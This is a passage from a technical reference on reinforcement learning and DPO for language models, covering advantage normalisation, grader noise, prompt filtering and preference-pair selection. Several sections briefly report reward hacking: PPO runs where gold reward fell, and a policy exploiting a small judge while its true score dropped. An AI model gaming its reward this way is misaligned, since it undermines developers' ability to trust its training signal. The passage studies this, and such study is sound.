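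The edit that lowered the score for headers and raised it for list markers had the best forecast and at first narrowed the gap the most, by 0.029 standard deviations relative to the placebo. By the end it had widened the gap by 0.232, the worst result of the six edits, and gold reward had fallen by 0.220. A short trial run would have misled a developer as badly as the forecast did, because the observed ranking at step 25 was also the reverse of the ranking at step 200. All six edits changed the gap by less than 0.03 at first, so the near-perfect early ranking concerned effects that hardly mattered.

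These runs also give cleaner evidence about scale than the Pythia experiments. The edited reward models differed in within-prompt spread, with the widest at 1.56 times the placebo's, and under RLOO a wider spread acts like a higher learning rate. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment from three starting policies after rescaling every reward model to the same initial spread. The increase in response length over the placebo under the three reward models with the widest original spread fell from 134 tokens to 68, partly because the placebo's own responses were longer. The ranking still reversed, with the rank correlation going from 1.00 to −0.60. Under GRPO, which equalises the spread for every prompt at every step, the correlation went from 0.89 to −0.83. Scale thus affected how far the policies moved, but it can't explain why the early ranking failed.

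Wang and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient $\beta$. In theory, lowering it can compensate for small reward differences. They raised the scores for headers and list markers and trained with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025. Headers and list markers initially increased at nearly the same rate for all three values. The estimated final increases were 3.9, 6.0 and 7.4 per response, respectively. If the policies had reached the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, cutting $\beta$ to a quarter would have quadrupled the increase instead of roughly doubling it. A weaker penalty can therefore only partly compensate for compressed rewards, at least over 400 steps.

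The cause of the reversal remains unclear. The edits with the worst final results were mostly those after which the policy moved furthest in KL divergence, and it moved furthest when the edit had lowered the score for headers. A follow-up compared raising and lowering that score by the same amount. The policy again moved further after the cut, but gold reward didn't fall correspondingly. When the researchers recomputed the covariance at step 400, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at $\beta = 0.02$ and changed sign at $\beta = 0.005$. A covariance describes the policy that generated the samples, so it can become useless once training has changed that policy enough.

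The three real replacement reward models ranked in the same order early in training and at step 200. All three narrowed the gap and raised gold reward at both points. The one trained on 80,000 pairs did best throughout, and its gain in gold reward grew from 0.071 to 0.273. This is more encouraging for ordinary practice, where developers usually replace a reward model with a better one. But three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and all the policies in the study had the same architecture and only 1.7 billion parameters.

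### A rubric judge with nearly constant scores

Compressed scores can also arise unintentionally. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on science questions, each with its own rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the weighted total is the reward.

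Most of the researchers' judges were probes. A probe is a small linear classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model, which itself stays unchanged. These probes were trained to predict whether GPT-4o would consider a criterion met. As this reference uses the terms, they fall between LLM judges and reward models. The researchers compared them with an 8-billion-parameter LLM judge that wrote "yes" or "no" verdicts. All runs used GRPO with four responses per prompt, the same 4-billion-parameter starting policy and the same settings, so only the judge differed. GPT-4o then scored the trained policies on 100 held-out questions.

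| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on criteria | Score of the trained policy | Within-group standard deviation at step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | not reported |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.032 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | not reported |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.0005 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.102 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232, and training with any of the judges raised that score. Training with the most accurate judge produced the smallest improvement, and Xie and colleagues suggest that its nearly constant scores gave GRPO little training signal. At step 800, the 8B probe's average reward was 1.000, and all four responses in every inspected group scored above 0.95.

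The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The standard deviations come from only eight groups of four responses per judge, measured at the end of training, after each policy had trained against its own judge for 800 steps. The 8B probe's scores may have varied little from the start, or the variation may have shrunk as the policy learned to get full marks. One response from that policy contained repeated formatting debris and scored 0 with GPT-4o, which fits the second possibility. Measurements from the first few steps would help distinguish the two.

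Spread tends to shrink during this kind of training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracked it in a larger sample from another GRPO project with rubric rewards. The share of groups whose responses all scored the same stayed close to a quarter (24.2% at step 50 and 22.4% at step 700), but the average within-group standard deviation declined steadily from 0.073.

GRPO may also still learn when the standard deviation is 0.0005. Unless the scores in a group are almost exactly equal, group normalisation restores the advantages to full size, and the policy takes normal steps in response to differences in the third or fourth decimal place, which may be mostly noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem for image generators, whose common reward models give very similar scores to all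 images for the same prompt. It argues that the division magnifies trivial differences until the policy mostly optimises for them, and image quality declines while the reward keeps rising. The 8B probe's policy could have failed in this way even if its gradient was never small.

The ranking of the judges is uncertain, partly because each judge had only one run with one random seed. The 95% intervals for agreement barely overlap between the 1.7B probe (0.573 to 0.708) and the 8B probe (0.432 to 0.575, with an estimate of 0.506), but the interval for the written verdicts (0.523 to 0.662) overlaps heavily with both. The agreement figures come from probes trained on about 18,000 criterion labels, whereas the researchers fitted the probe for reinforcement learning on only 3,766. The figures also measure agreement on single criteria, not how often a judge correctly ranks two responses to the same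 question. The judge with the widest spread came second, which suggests that spread alone does not make a judge effective for training.

### The missing PPO runs

None of these experiments used PPO. Razin and colleagues chose RLOO because it needs far fewer resources, and also used GRPO for some policies. Wang and colleagues used both methods, and Xie and colleagues used only GRPO. All three studies thus avoided the errors of PPO's critic. Those errors don't shrink along with the within-prompt differences, so weak differences could harm training more under PPO than these results indicate.

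*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models under PPO, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and a larger public reward model as the gold reward. Three of the reward models performed about equally well in best-of-n on 500 held-out prompts. When PPO was run with either of two of them, the gold reward soon fell, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. The three models had learned from preferences in different ways, and the experiment did not control how much their rewards varied within a prompt. The results are evidence that best-of-n can miss differences between reward models that matter in PPO, but the experiment doesn't test whether small within-prompt reward differences caused the drop.

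## Training experiments that change normalisation, noise and prompt selection

GRPO's group normalisation divides a prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which undoes any compression of the scores. It also enlarges random error by the same factor, so it remedies slow training only if the differences between scores mostly reflect quality.

### Three ways to scale an advantage

Suppose the responses to one prompt score 0, 0.5 and 1, and the responses to another score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* to argue against group normalisation. After subtracting each group's mean, a developer can leave the deviations unscaled, divide them all by the standard deviation of the whole batch, or divide each group's deviations by that group's own standard deviation.

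| Scaling | Advantages for 0, 0.5, 1 | Advantages for 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −0.05, 0, 0.05 |
| Batch | −1.72, 0, 1.72 | −0.17, 0, 0.17 |
| Group | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

If a reward model compressed every score tenfold, the first row would shrink tenfold and the other two would stay the same. Batch scaling, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* uses, therefore corrects a uniform compression while keeping the relative weights of the prompts. Group scaling also restores full-sized updates on prompts whose scores are closer together than those of other prompts. It divides a prompt's gradient, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,g)$, by $\sigma_r$, which removes the spread of the rewards from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the gradient, so closely spaced scores no longer slow training.

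### Fresh noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the drawback with a simple model. Each score is the response's true quality plus independent noise, $r = f + \varepsilon$, with new noise drawn every time a response is scored. Let $\sigma_f$ be the within-prompt standard deviation of quality and $\tau$ that of the noise.

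Because the noise is independent of quality, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,f) = \sigma_f^2$, and the variance of the score is $\sigma_f^2 + \tau^2$. Subtracting a constant or dividing by a positive number leaves a correlation unchanged, so in a large group the correlation between advantage and quality is

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat A, f) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f\sqrt{\sigma_f^2+\tau^2}} = \frac{\sigma_f}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2+\tau^2}}.$$

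With $\sigma_f = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, the correlation is 0.32 and noise makes up 90% of the variance of the advantages. The useful part of the average update is proportional to the correlation, while the random scatter of normalised advantages stays the same size. Averaging $n$ samples reduces the scatter by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the number of samples needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation. In this example, training needs ten times as many samples as it would with noiseless scores.

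The correlation for a single prompt is the same under all three scalings, but group scaling changes how much each prompt contributes to the update. Suppose half the prompts in a batch are clear ($\sigma_f = 1$), half are close ($\sigma_f = 0.1$), the noise is 0.3 on both, and the same change in the policy raises the reward on both. Group scaling increases the close prompts' share of the update's variance from 8% to 50%, and 90% of that share is noise. Estimating the shared direction equally well then takes 25% more samples than without scaling.

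The comparison reverses if the noise on the close prompts is also ten times smaller, as it would be if the reward model had only compressed its scores there. Training without scaling then needs 67% more samples than training with group scaling. Group normalisation therefore works well when scores are compressed, but poorly when the signal is weak and the noise stays constant.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with two responses per prompt, group scaling keeps only the sign of the score difference. If quality and noise are normally distributed and the correlation between score and quality is 0.32, the higher-scoring response is better only 60% of the time. The other 40% of updates favour the worse response and are just as large as the correct ones. Larger score differences are more reliable, and discarding their size loses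 about as much precision as discarding 36% of the samples.

Weng and colleagues measured fresh noise in a reward that combines a language model's rubric judgements with its overall score. They scored the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times. The sign of a response's advantage flipped between scorings 18.6% of the time, and 11.8% of the time once they added programs that check explicit requirements such as word counts. If these figures are disagreement rates between pairs of scorings and the scores are roughly normal, fresh noise made up about 17% of the within-prompt variance without the programs and 7% with them, far below the 90% in the example above. The share may be higher on ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose prompts whose responses differed in how many checks they passed.

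A trained reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so it adds no new random noise when it rescores a response. Its errors still vary between responses and so disturb each update, but sampling more responses does not average out errors that correlate with a feature of the text.

### Training without the division

The clearest evidence against group normalisation with a learned reward comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt scored by Athene-RM-8B, a Bradley–Terry reward model. They ran GRPO with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation, first on the quality score alone and then on that score multiplied by a measure of how much each response differed from the others in its group. Their own method, DARLING, measures difference in meaning and omits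 the division. The table gives win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, with division | Without | Arena-Hard creative writing, with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

The untrained model scored 31.9 and 7.1, so most of the gain came from training itself, but removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons. The first row is the best test. The other two are harder to interpret because, as Gao and colleagues prove, subtracting the group mean itself changes what the policy optimises when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group.

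Li, Zhang and colleagues trained only one model per variant, and the two Arena-Hard intervals in the first row overlap slightly (57.6 to 65.6 and 64.6 to 70.8). Removing the division also changes the average size of the advantages, which changes the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. The researchers did not measure how noisy Athene-RM-8B's scores were, so the experiment supports removing the division in this setting but does not confirm why it helps.

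Weng and colleagues controlled the average size of the advantages better. They replaced division by the group's standard deviation with multiplication by six, so a group with a standard deviation of 1/6 gets the same advantages under both versions. Their policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B supplied the model-based scores, and the training algorithm was GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens. The two versions improved at about the same rate at first, but the version without the division later did better and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. The late divergence fits the noise model, since they observe that the responses in a group become more alike in overall quality during training, so noise makes up more of the reward differences that the division enlarges. But they present the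 run as a diagnostic and report it only as smoothed curves. Their main results don't test the effect of the division, because all of those runs omit it.

A third study found the opposite in its smallest model. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer Reddit requests for film, book and music recommendations with a list of 20 titles. Each film request had answers from 5.3 people on average. The standard method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people at random and rewards each title in the model's list that this person suggested.

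Drawing a person adds fresh noise to the advantages, which the researchers could measure and remove. On the film data, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages. The remaining 15% implies a correlation of 0.39 between an advantage and its average over all the people who might have been drawn.

Li, Jiang and colleagues compared group scaling with batch scaling rather than with no scaling, so both versions kept a normal step size. The scores below are the percentage of a person's suggestions that appeared in Qwen3.5-2B's list after 2,000 steps.

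| Reward for a listed title | How requests enter training | Group scaling | Batch scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the drawn person named it | once per person who replied | 20.97 | 20.43 |
| 1 if the drawn person named it | all equally often | 21.13 | 20.93 |
| Share of people who named it | all equally often | 22.53 | 21.95 |
| 1 if anyone named it | all equally often | 22.53 | 21.84 |

Group scaling did better in every row of the table, including the rows with the noisiest reward. Outside the table, results for the first row's reward were mixed. Group scaling led in six of ten combinations of model and dataset and batch scaling led in four, but most combinations were run with only one random seed. Removing the noise mattered more than the choice of scaling. Replacing the drawn person with the average over everyone raised the score by 1.4 points under group scaling and 1.0 under batch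 scaling. With the last row's reward, training needed only 25% to 53% as many steps to reach the validation score that Rank-GRPO had after 2,000 steps.

### Why binary rewards behave differently

Noise did not make group scaling harmful in the recommender study, probably because most of its rewards were 0 or 1. When a group of $G$ such rewards contains both values, its standard deviation is at least $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, which occurs when one response differs from all the others, and at most 1/2. For $G = 8$ these limits are 0.33 and 0.5, so group scaling weights one mixed group at most about 1.51 times as heavily as another, a bound that Li, Jiang and colleagues prove. For $G = 64$ the factor is about 4.

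The standard deviation of dense scores within a group can be arbitrarily small. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so at the value of 0.0005 that Xie and colleagues measured for their 8B probe, it multiplies the differences between scores by about 2,000.

The averaged reward in the recommender study lies between the two cases. A title that one of 40 people named earns 1/40. If only one list in the group contains that title, group scaling gives it the same advantage as a title that all 40 people named. One Llama-3.2-3B run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. Qwen3.5-2B trained normally with the same reward after the researchers added a control on list length, so such amplification risks divergence but does not guarantee it.

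A small spread also means something different when the reward is correctness. If one answer in eight is correct, the spread is fairly small because success is rare, and the policy should learn from that one answer. If eight essays have nearly equal scores, they may be about equally good. Group scaling would still turn the slight differences in their scores into full-sized updates, whereas eight correct answers would all get an advantage of zero.

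Li, Zhang and colleagues found that removing group scaling made little difference on maths problems with binary rewards, which they attribute to the absence of noise. Another explanation, based on the bound, is that group scaling hardly changes the weights of mixed groups when rewards are binary, so removing it should have little effect even if the grader makes mistakes.

### How much grader error training tolerates

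On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can add a known amount of error to a correct grader. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a grader that gives a reward of 1 or 0 and sometimes errs. They measure the grader's quality with Youden's index $J$, the share of correct answers it rewards minus the share of wrong answers it rewards. $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random.

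Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer. A correct answer earns $J$ more than a wrong one on average, and group normalisation divides this gap by the standard deviation $\sigma(p)$ of the noisy reward. In the simplest version of the model, with large groups and small steps,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The sign of $J$ alone decides the direction. If it is positive, wrong answers die out however noisy the grader is. If it is zero nothing changes on average, and if it is negative the policy learns to be wrong. Hence the paper's slogan that noise affects the rate of learning and not its fate.

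The learning speed relative to a perfect grader is $J\sqrt{p(1-p)}/\sigma(p)$. This ratio equals the correlation between the noisy reward and correctness, so the model agrees with the formula for fresh noise. At $p = 0.5$ with equal error rates, the ratio is $J$, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a grader with $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps. The slowdown is greater once the policy is good. If the grader misjudges 25% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, the ratio falls to 0.11 at $p = 0.01$, because most low rewards then go to correct answers. Integrating the equation shows that reducing wrong answers from 50% to 1% takes 4.9 times as long as with a perfect grader.

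Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They flipped unit test outcomes at random and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | Wrong answers rewarded | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
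| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning followed the sign of $J$, as predicted. The runs are too short to show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training. For the last grader, the equation predicts learning at less than a tenth of the speed of clean training, but accuracy collapsed almost completely. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong responses, which the software scored as 0, may have lowered the effective $J$ further.

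Of the two graders with $J = 0.3$, the one that never rejects a correct answer did worse. Rad and colleagues relate the gap to their late-training rates, but those rates favour the grader that did worse. Group normalisation early in training is a better explanation. When 87% of answers are wrong, a grader that rewards no wrong answers gives few rewards, so $\sigma(p)$ is small and dividing by it enlarges the signal. In the large-group equation, initial learning is 2.3 times as fast with this grader as with the other. A direct calculation for groups of eight gives a factor of only 1.25, if all problems are equally hard.

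Adding a KL penalty changes the conclusion about the final policy. In Rad and colleagues' extended model, the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the reference policy, and a grader with a lower $J$ leaves more wrong answers at that point. RLHF normally uses a KL penalty, so fresh noise can lower the final quality as well as slow training.

### Errors shared by a group and errors that differ within it

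Training with two graders that have the same error rate can produce very different policies. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained two models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and scored them on 90 others. It flipped 10% of test results in four ways. The table shows the final scores on the correct tests. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

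| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results of all responses in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for all responses in a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results of one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

All four kinds of noise give a response the same expected reward. But flipping a whole group replaces every reward $r$ with $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. With a flip rate of $e$, the average advantage vector is $(1-2e)$ times the correct one, or 80% of it at a rate of 10%. If the rewards in a group are all equal, they remain equal after a flip, so the group still produces no update.

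Grading errors that affect each response separately create reward differences between responses that should score the same. If a group holds eight correct programs and the grader rejects one, that program gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each. At a 10% error rate, the grader rejects at least one program in 57% of groups where all eight are correct. These all-correct groups become common as the policy improves, which may be why the models trained with separate flips ended lower.

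Whole-group flips did little visible harm even at higher rates. For Qwen3 8B, the average of two late evaluations was within one point of clean training at flip rates up to 20% and two points below it at 30%. Performance dropped substantially from 40%. These estimates are quite uncertain, and at 20% the 95% interval for the difference from clean training is −2.9 to +1.8 points. The evidence comparing noise types is weaker still, because the results for separate flips come from two runs for Qwen3 8B and one for GLM4 9B.

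The results on separate errors are more relevant to preference scores. When a reward model scores a prompt's responses one at a time, nothing should make it reverse all of them together, and if it overrates them all by the same amount, the error cancels in the advantages.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. Errors that the policy can learn to exploit would be expected to produce this pattern, whereas random flips at a fixed rate would not, but one run per judge can't establish the cause.

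### Groups with identical rewards

When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and rescaling cannot recover a signal. If the loss includes a KL penalty, such a group only pulls the policy back towards the reference. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DAPO* that the number of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to the update and the gradient became noisier.

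Their remedy, dynamic sampling, draws extra prompts and discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong until the batch is full. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems with 16 answers per prompt. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 42% to 50%. They also report that training reached the same accuracy sooner, but they show this only as a curve and don't quantify the speed-up. Because they added the changes one after another, the eight-point gain measures the effect of dynamic sampling on top of the other changes, not on plain GRPO.

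The discarded answers cost computing time. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $s$ and keeps answering until it has at least one success and one failure. The expected waiting times for the two outcomes are $1/s$ and $1/(1-s)$, and the first answer always supplies one of them, so the expected number of answers is

$$\frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{1-s} - 1 = \frac{1}{s(1-s)} - 1.$$

Dynamic sampling discards whole groups and moves on to other prompts, so it requires a slightly different number of responses. The last column gives this number, which is 16 divided by the probability that a group of 16 is mixed.

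| Success rate | Answers until both outcomes appear | Answers generated per mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 100 | 108 |

Yu and colleagues report that filtering had little effect on total training time, since the longest answers determine how long a round takes and training needed fewer rounds. For Li, Jiang and colleagues, however, filtering tripled the time per step of Rank-GRPO and raised its score by only about 0.2 points at both model sizes they tested. The ties in their task came mostly from how the reward was calculated. When they scored lists against one randomly drawn person's suggestions, 55% of comparisons within a group had no signal, compared with 12% when they used everyone's suggestions. With a better reward, training can use groups that filtering would discard.

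Newer methods try to avoid generating these groups. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* describes GRESO, which uses a prompt's past rewards to predict whether it will be uninformative and skips it if so, and a method by Qu and colleagues that keeps a Bayesian estimate of each prompt's success rate. The paper's own method, SPO, draws prompts with a weight of $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)} + 0.05$, where $\hat v$ is a running estimate of the success rate. A prompt that the policy solves half the time gets a weight of 0.55, compared with 0.15 for a success rate of 1% and 0.05 for a prompt it never solves. The constant means that every prompt can still be drawn, in case the policy becomes able to solve it. With Qwen3-8B, SPO beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 points on five maths benchmarks, measured by majority vote over 32 answers. SPO also changes the baseline and the normalisation, so only part of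 this gain can come from choosing prompts.

### Filtering by spread when rewards are learned

Learned scores are almost never exactly equal, so a developer who wants to filter prompts has to set a minimum spread. A mixed group from a correct binary grader always contains a real difference in quality, but the observed variance of a learned reward is $\sigma_f^2 + \tau^2$, and a filter on spread can't separate the quality differences ($\sigma_f$) from the reward error ($\tau$). A prompt with $\sigma_f = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.1$ has the same expected variance as one with $\sigma_f = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, but the correlation between advantage and quality is 0.95 for the first and 0.32 for the second.

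Filtering for prompts with a wide reward spread can select useful prompts or noisy ones, depending on whether the real differences or the noise varies more from prompt to prompt. Filtering helps if the noise is about the same everywhere, because prompts with a wide spread then have larger real differences. But if the real differences are similar everywhere and the reward model is much less reliable on some prompts, such as unusual or technical ones, filtering concentrates training on the prompts where its scores are worst. The filtering experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Li, Jiang and colleagues don't settle this, because they computed rewards by matching answers or titles rather than with a learned model.

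A second score for each response would help developers select prompts. If the two scores have independent errors, their within-prompt covariance estimates $\sigma_f^2$ without the noise, so a developer could keep the prompts on which both scores rank the responses similarly. For an LLM judge whose verdicts vary randomly between runs, running it twice removes that variation from the estimate. For a trained reward model, the second score has to come from a different model, and any errors the two models share will still be counted as differences in quality.

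## DPO experiments that compare large-gap and small-gap pairs

Published experiments conflict on which preference pairs developers should train on when they have more than they need. Some found that DPO learns best from pairs with a large reward gap, others from pairs with a small one. Part of the conflict arises because the studies measured different gaps. Those that found large gaps better mostly used explicit margins, which come from an external reward model. The best-known result in favour of small gaps uses implicit margins, which come from a language model's own probabilities.

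Most of these studies report win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Unless stated otherwise, the win rates below are length-controlled, meaning corrected for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. A win rate near 35% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so a difference of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence.

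### Wide explicit margins help, up to a point

Guo and colleagues selected prompts by PVar, which is high when a reward model scores some of the policy's responses much higher than others. They used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and trained on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt.

| Policy | Prompts | Half with highest PVar | Random half | Half with lowest PVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
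| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The high-PVar half won all four comparisons, which is more convincing than the size of any one difference. Guo and colleagues also trained Llama on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar, keeping the existing response pairs. Llama reached 34.3%, compared with 32.5% after training on the full dataset and 24.8% before training. They call the labels human, but according to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 supplied them.

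This comparison lacks a random 10% of prompts as a control. It needs one because training on less data can help or hurt regardless of how the pairs are selected. When Qi and colleagues trained a policy on a random 10% of the Skywork preference dataset, it scored 19.6%, compared with 18.1% for the policy trained on all of it. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a random 10% of UltraFeedback, and it scored 22.7%, compared with 28.6% for training on the full dataset.

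Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the reward gap within each prompt while keeping the set of prompts the same. They drew 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they picked the responses with the highest and lowest scores and those with scores closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. These seven responses give 21 possible pairings. They trained each of four policies on each pairing, for a total of 84 runs.

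Pairing a chosen response at a reward of $\mu+2\sigma$ with a rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.18%, about three points higher than the usual pairing of the best and worst responses. Keeping the same prompts and chosen responses but taking the rejected responses from $\mu+\sigma$ gave a win rate of only 34.63%, so the drop of 13.5 points comes from the choice of rejected response.

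The DPO loss ignores the explicit margin, so why did the gap matter so much? Responses that are further apart in score differ more consistently in whatever the reward model favours. Suppose the winner's score is $\mu + a\sigma_r$ and the loser's is $\mu + b\sigma_r$, and that the average of $g$ among responses with a given score is a linear function of that score. Since $g$ averages zero over all the policy's responses, its average at $\mu + a\sigma_r$ is $a\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,g)/\sigma_r$. The average first DPO step is then along

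$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(a-b)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_y(r,g)}{\sigma_r} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(a-b)\,\frac{\nabla J_x}{\sigma_r}.$$

DPO on such pairs moves the policy in the direction of the policy gradient, with a step size proportional to the gap in standard deviations. A gap of $4\sigma$ gives an average step four times as large as a gap of $1\sigma$. If individual steps vary equally around the average in both cases, the larger gap requires a sixteenth as many pairs to estimate the direction with a given precision.

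Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the best and worst responses gave unsteady or declining results as the number of samples grew. By the earlier reasoning, these pairs should have worked even better, since the best and worst of 200 responses typically lie about $2.7\sigma$ from the mean if scores are normal. Training loss was lowest on these pairs, which led the researchers to suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may also have faults that the policy rarely repeats, so that learning to avoid them helps little. The researchers also tried responses at $3\sigma$ and $4\sigma$ and found no difference from using the extremes. That was almost guaranteed, because fewer than one in 200 normal scores lies more than $3\sigma$ above the mean, so the response closest to either target is usually the highest-scoring one.

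Guo and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the widest gaps are not the best. They compared PVar with a rule that picks the prompts with the largest difference between any two responses, and PVar did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. This may be because a single terrible response is enough to create a wide gap. If four of five responses score equally and the fifth is far worse, the gap can be very large, but PVar is at most 0.10. If three score equally well and two equally badly, PVar can reach 0.15. The results do not show that PVar's advantage grows when the reward model is weak, although Guo and colleagues state that it does. On prompts from the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset, the advantage was 0.4 points with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, 2.1 with the 3-billion one and 1.1 with the 1-billion one.

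In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that medium gaps worked best. They had an LLM judge score responses from 0 to 9, then trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT on equal numbers of pairs with different gaps. Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave an average score across several benchmarks that was 1.3 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.4 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 4 or more.

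Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum gap in GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 5, which cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 but changed the win rate by at most 2.4 points. Either the large-gap pairs were useful enough to make up for an eighty-fold reduction in data, or most of the data was redundant. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they had only one run per setting and no random subsets of the same size for comparison.

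Pairs with narrow reward gaps are also weak training data in image generation. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) generated four images per prompt and scored them with a reward model. Training on the pair with the widest reward gap for each prompt worked best, followed by training on all six pairs, then on the pair with the narrowest gap. The best and worst of four normally distributed scores are only about $2\sigma$ apart on average, so this experiment didn't reach the extremes that caused problems for Xiao and colleagues.

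### Small implicit margins

Qi and colleagues argue for training on small-gap pairs. They computed implicit margins using a DPO-trained Llama-3 model and the supervised model it started from, kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, and trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT on them.

| Dataset | Lowest implicit margins (10%) | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
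| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random sample on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Their margins, defined as the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, may also be far from zero. Pairs are ranked by signed margin, lowest first, so the first ones selected are those where the selecting model's implicit reward most strongly favors the labeled loser. If it favors the loser in more than 10% of pairs, every selected pair has a negative margin. Qi and colleagues' theoretical argument, however, assumes that margins are zero or positive.

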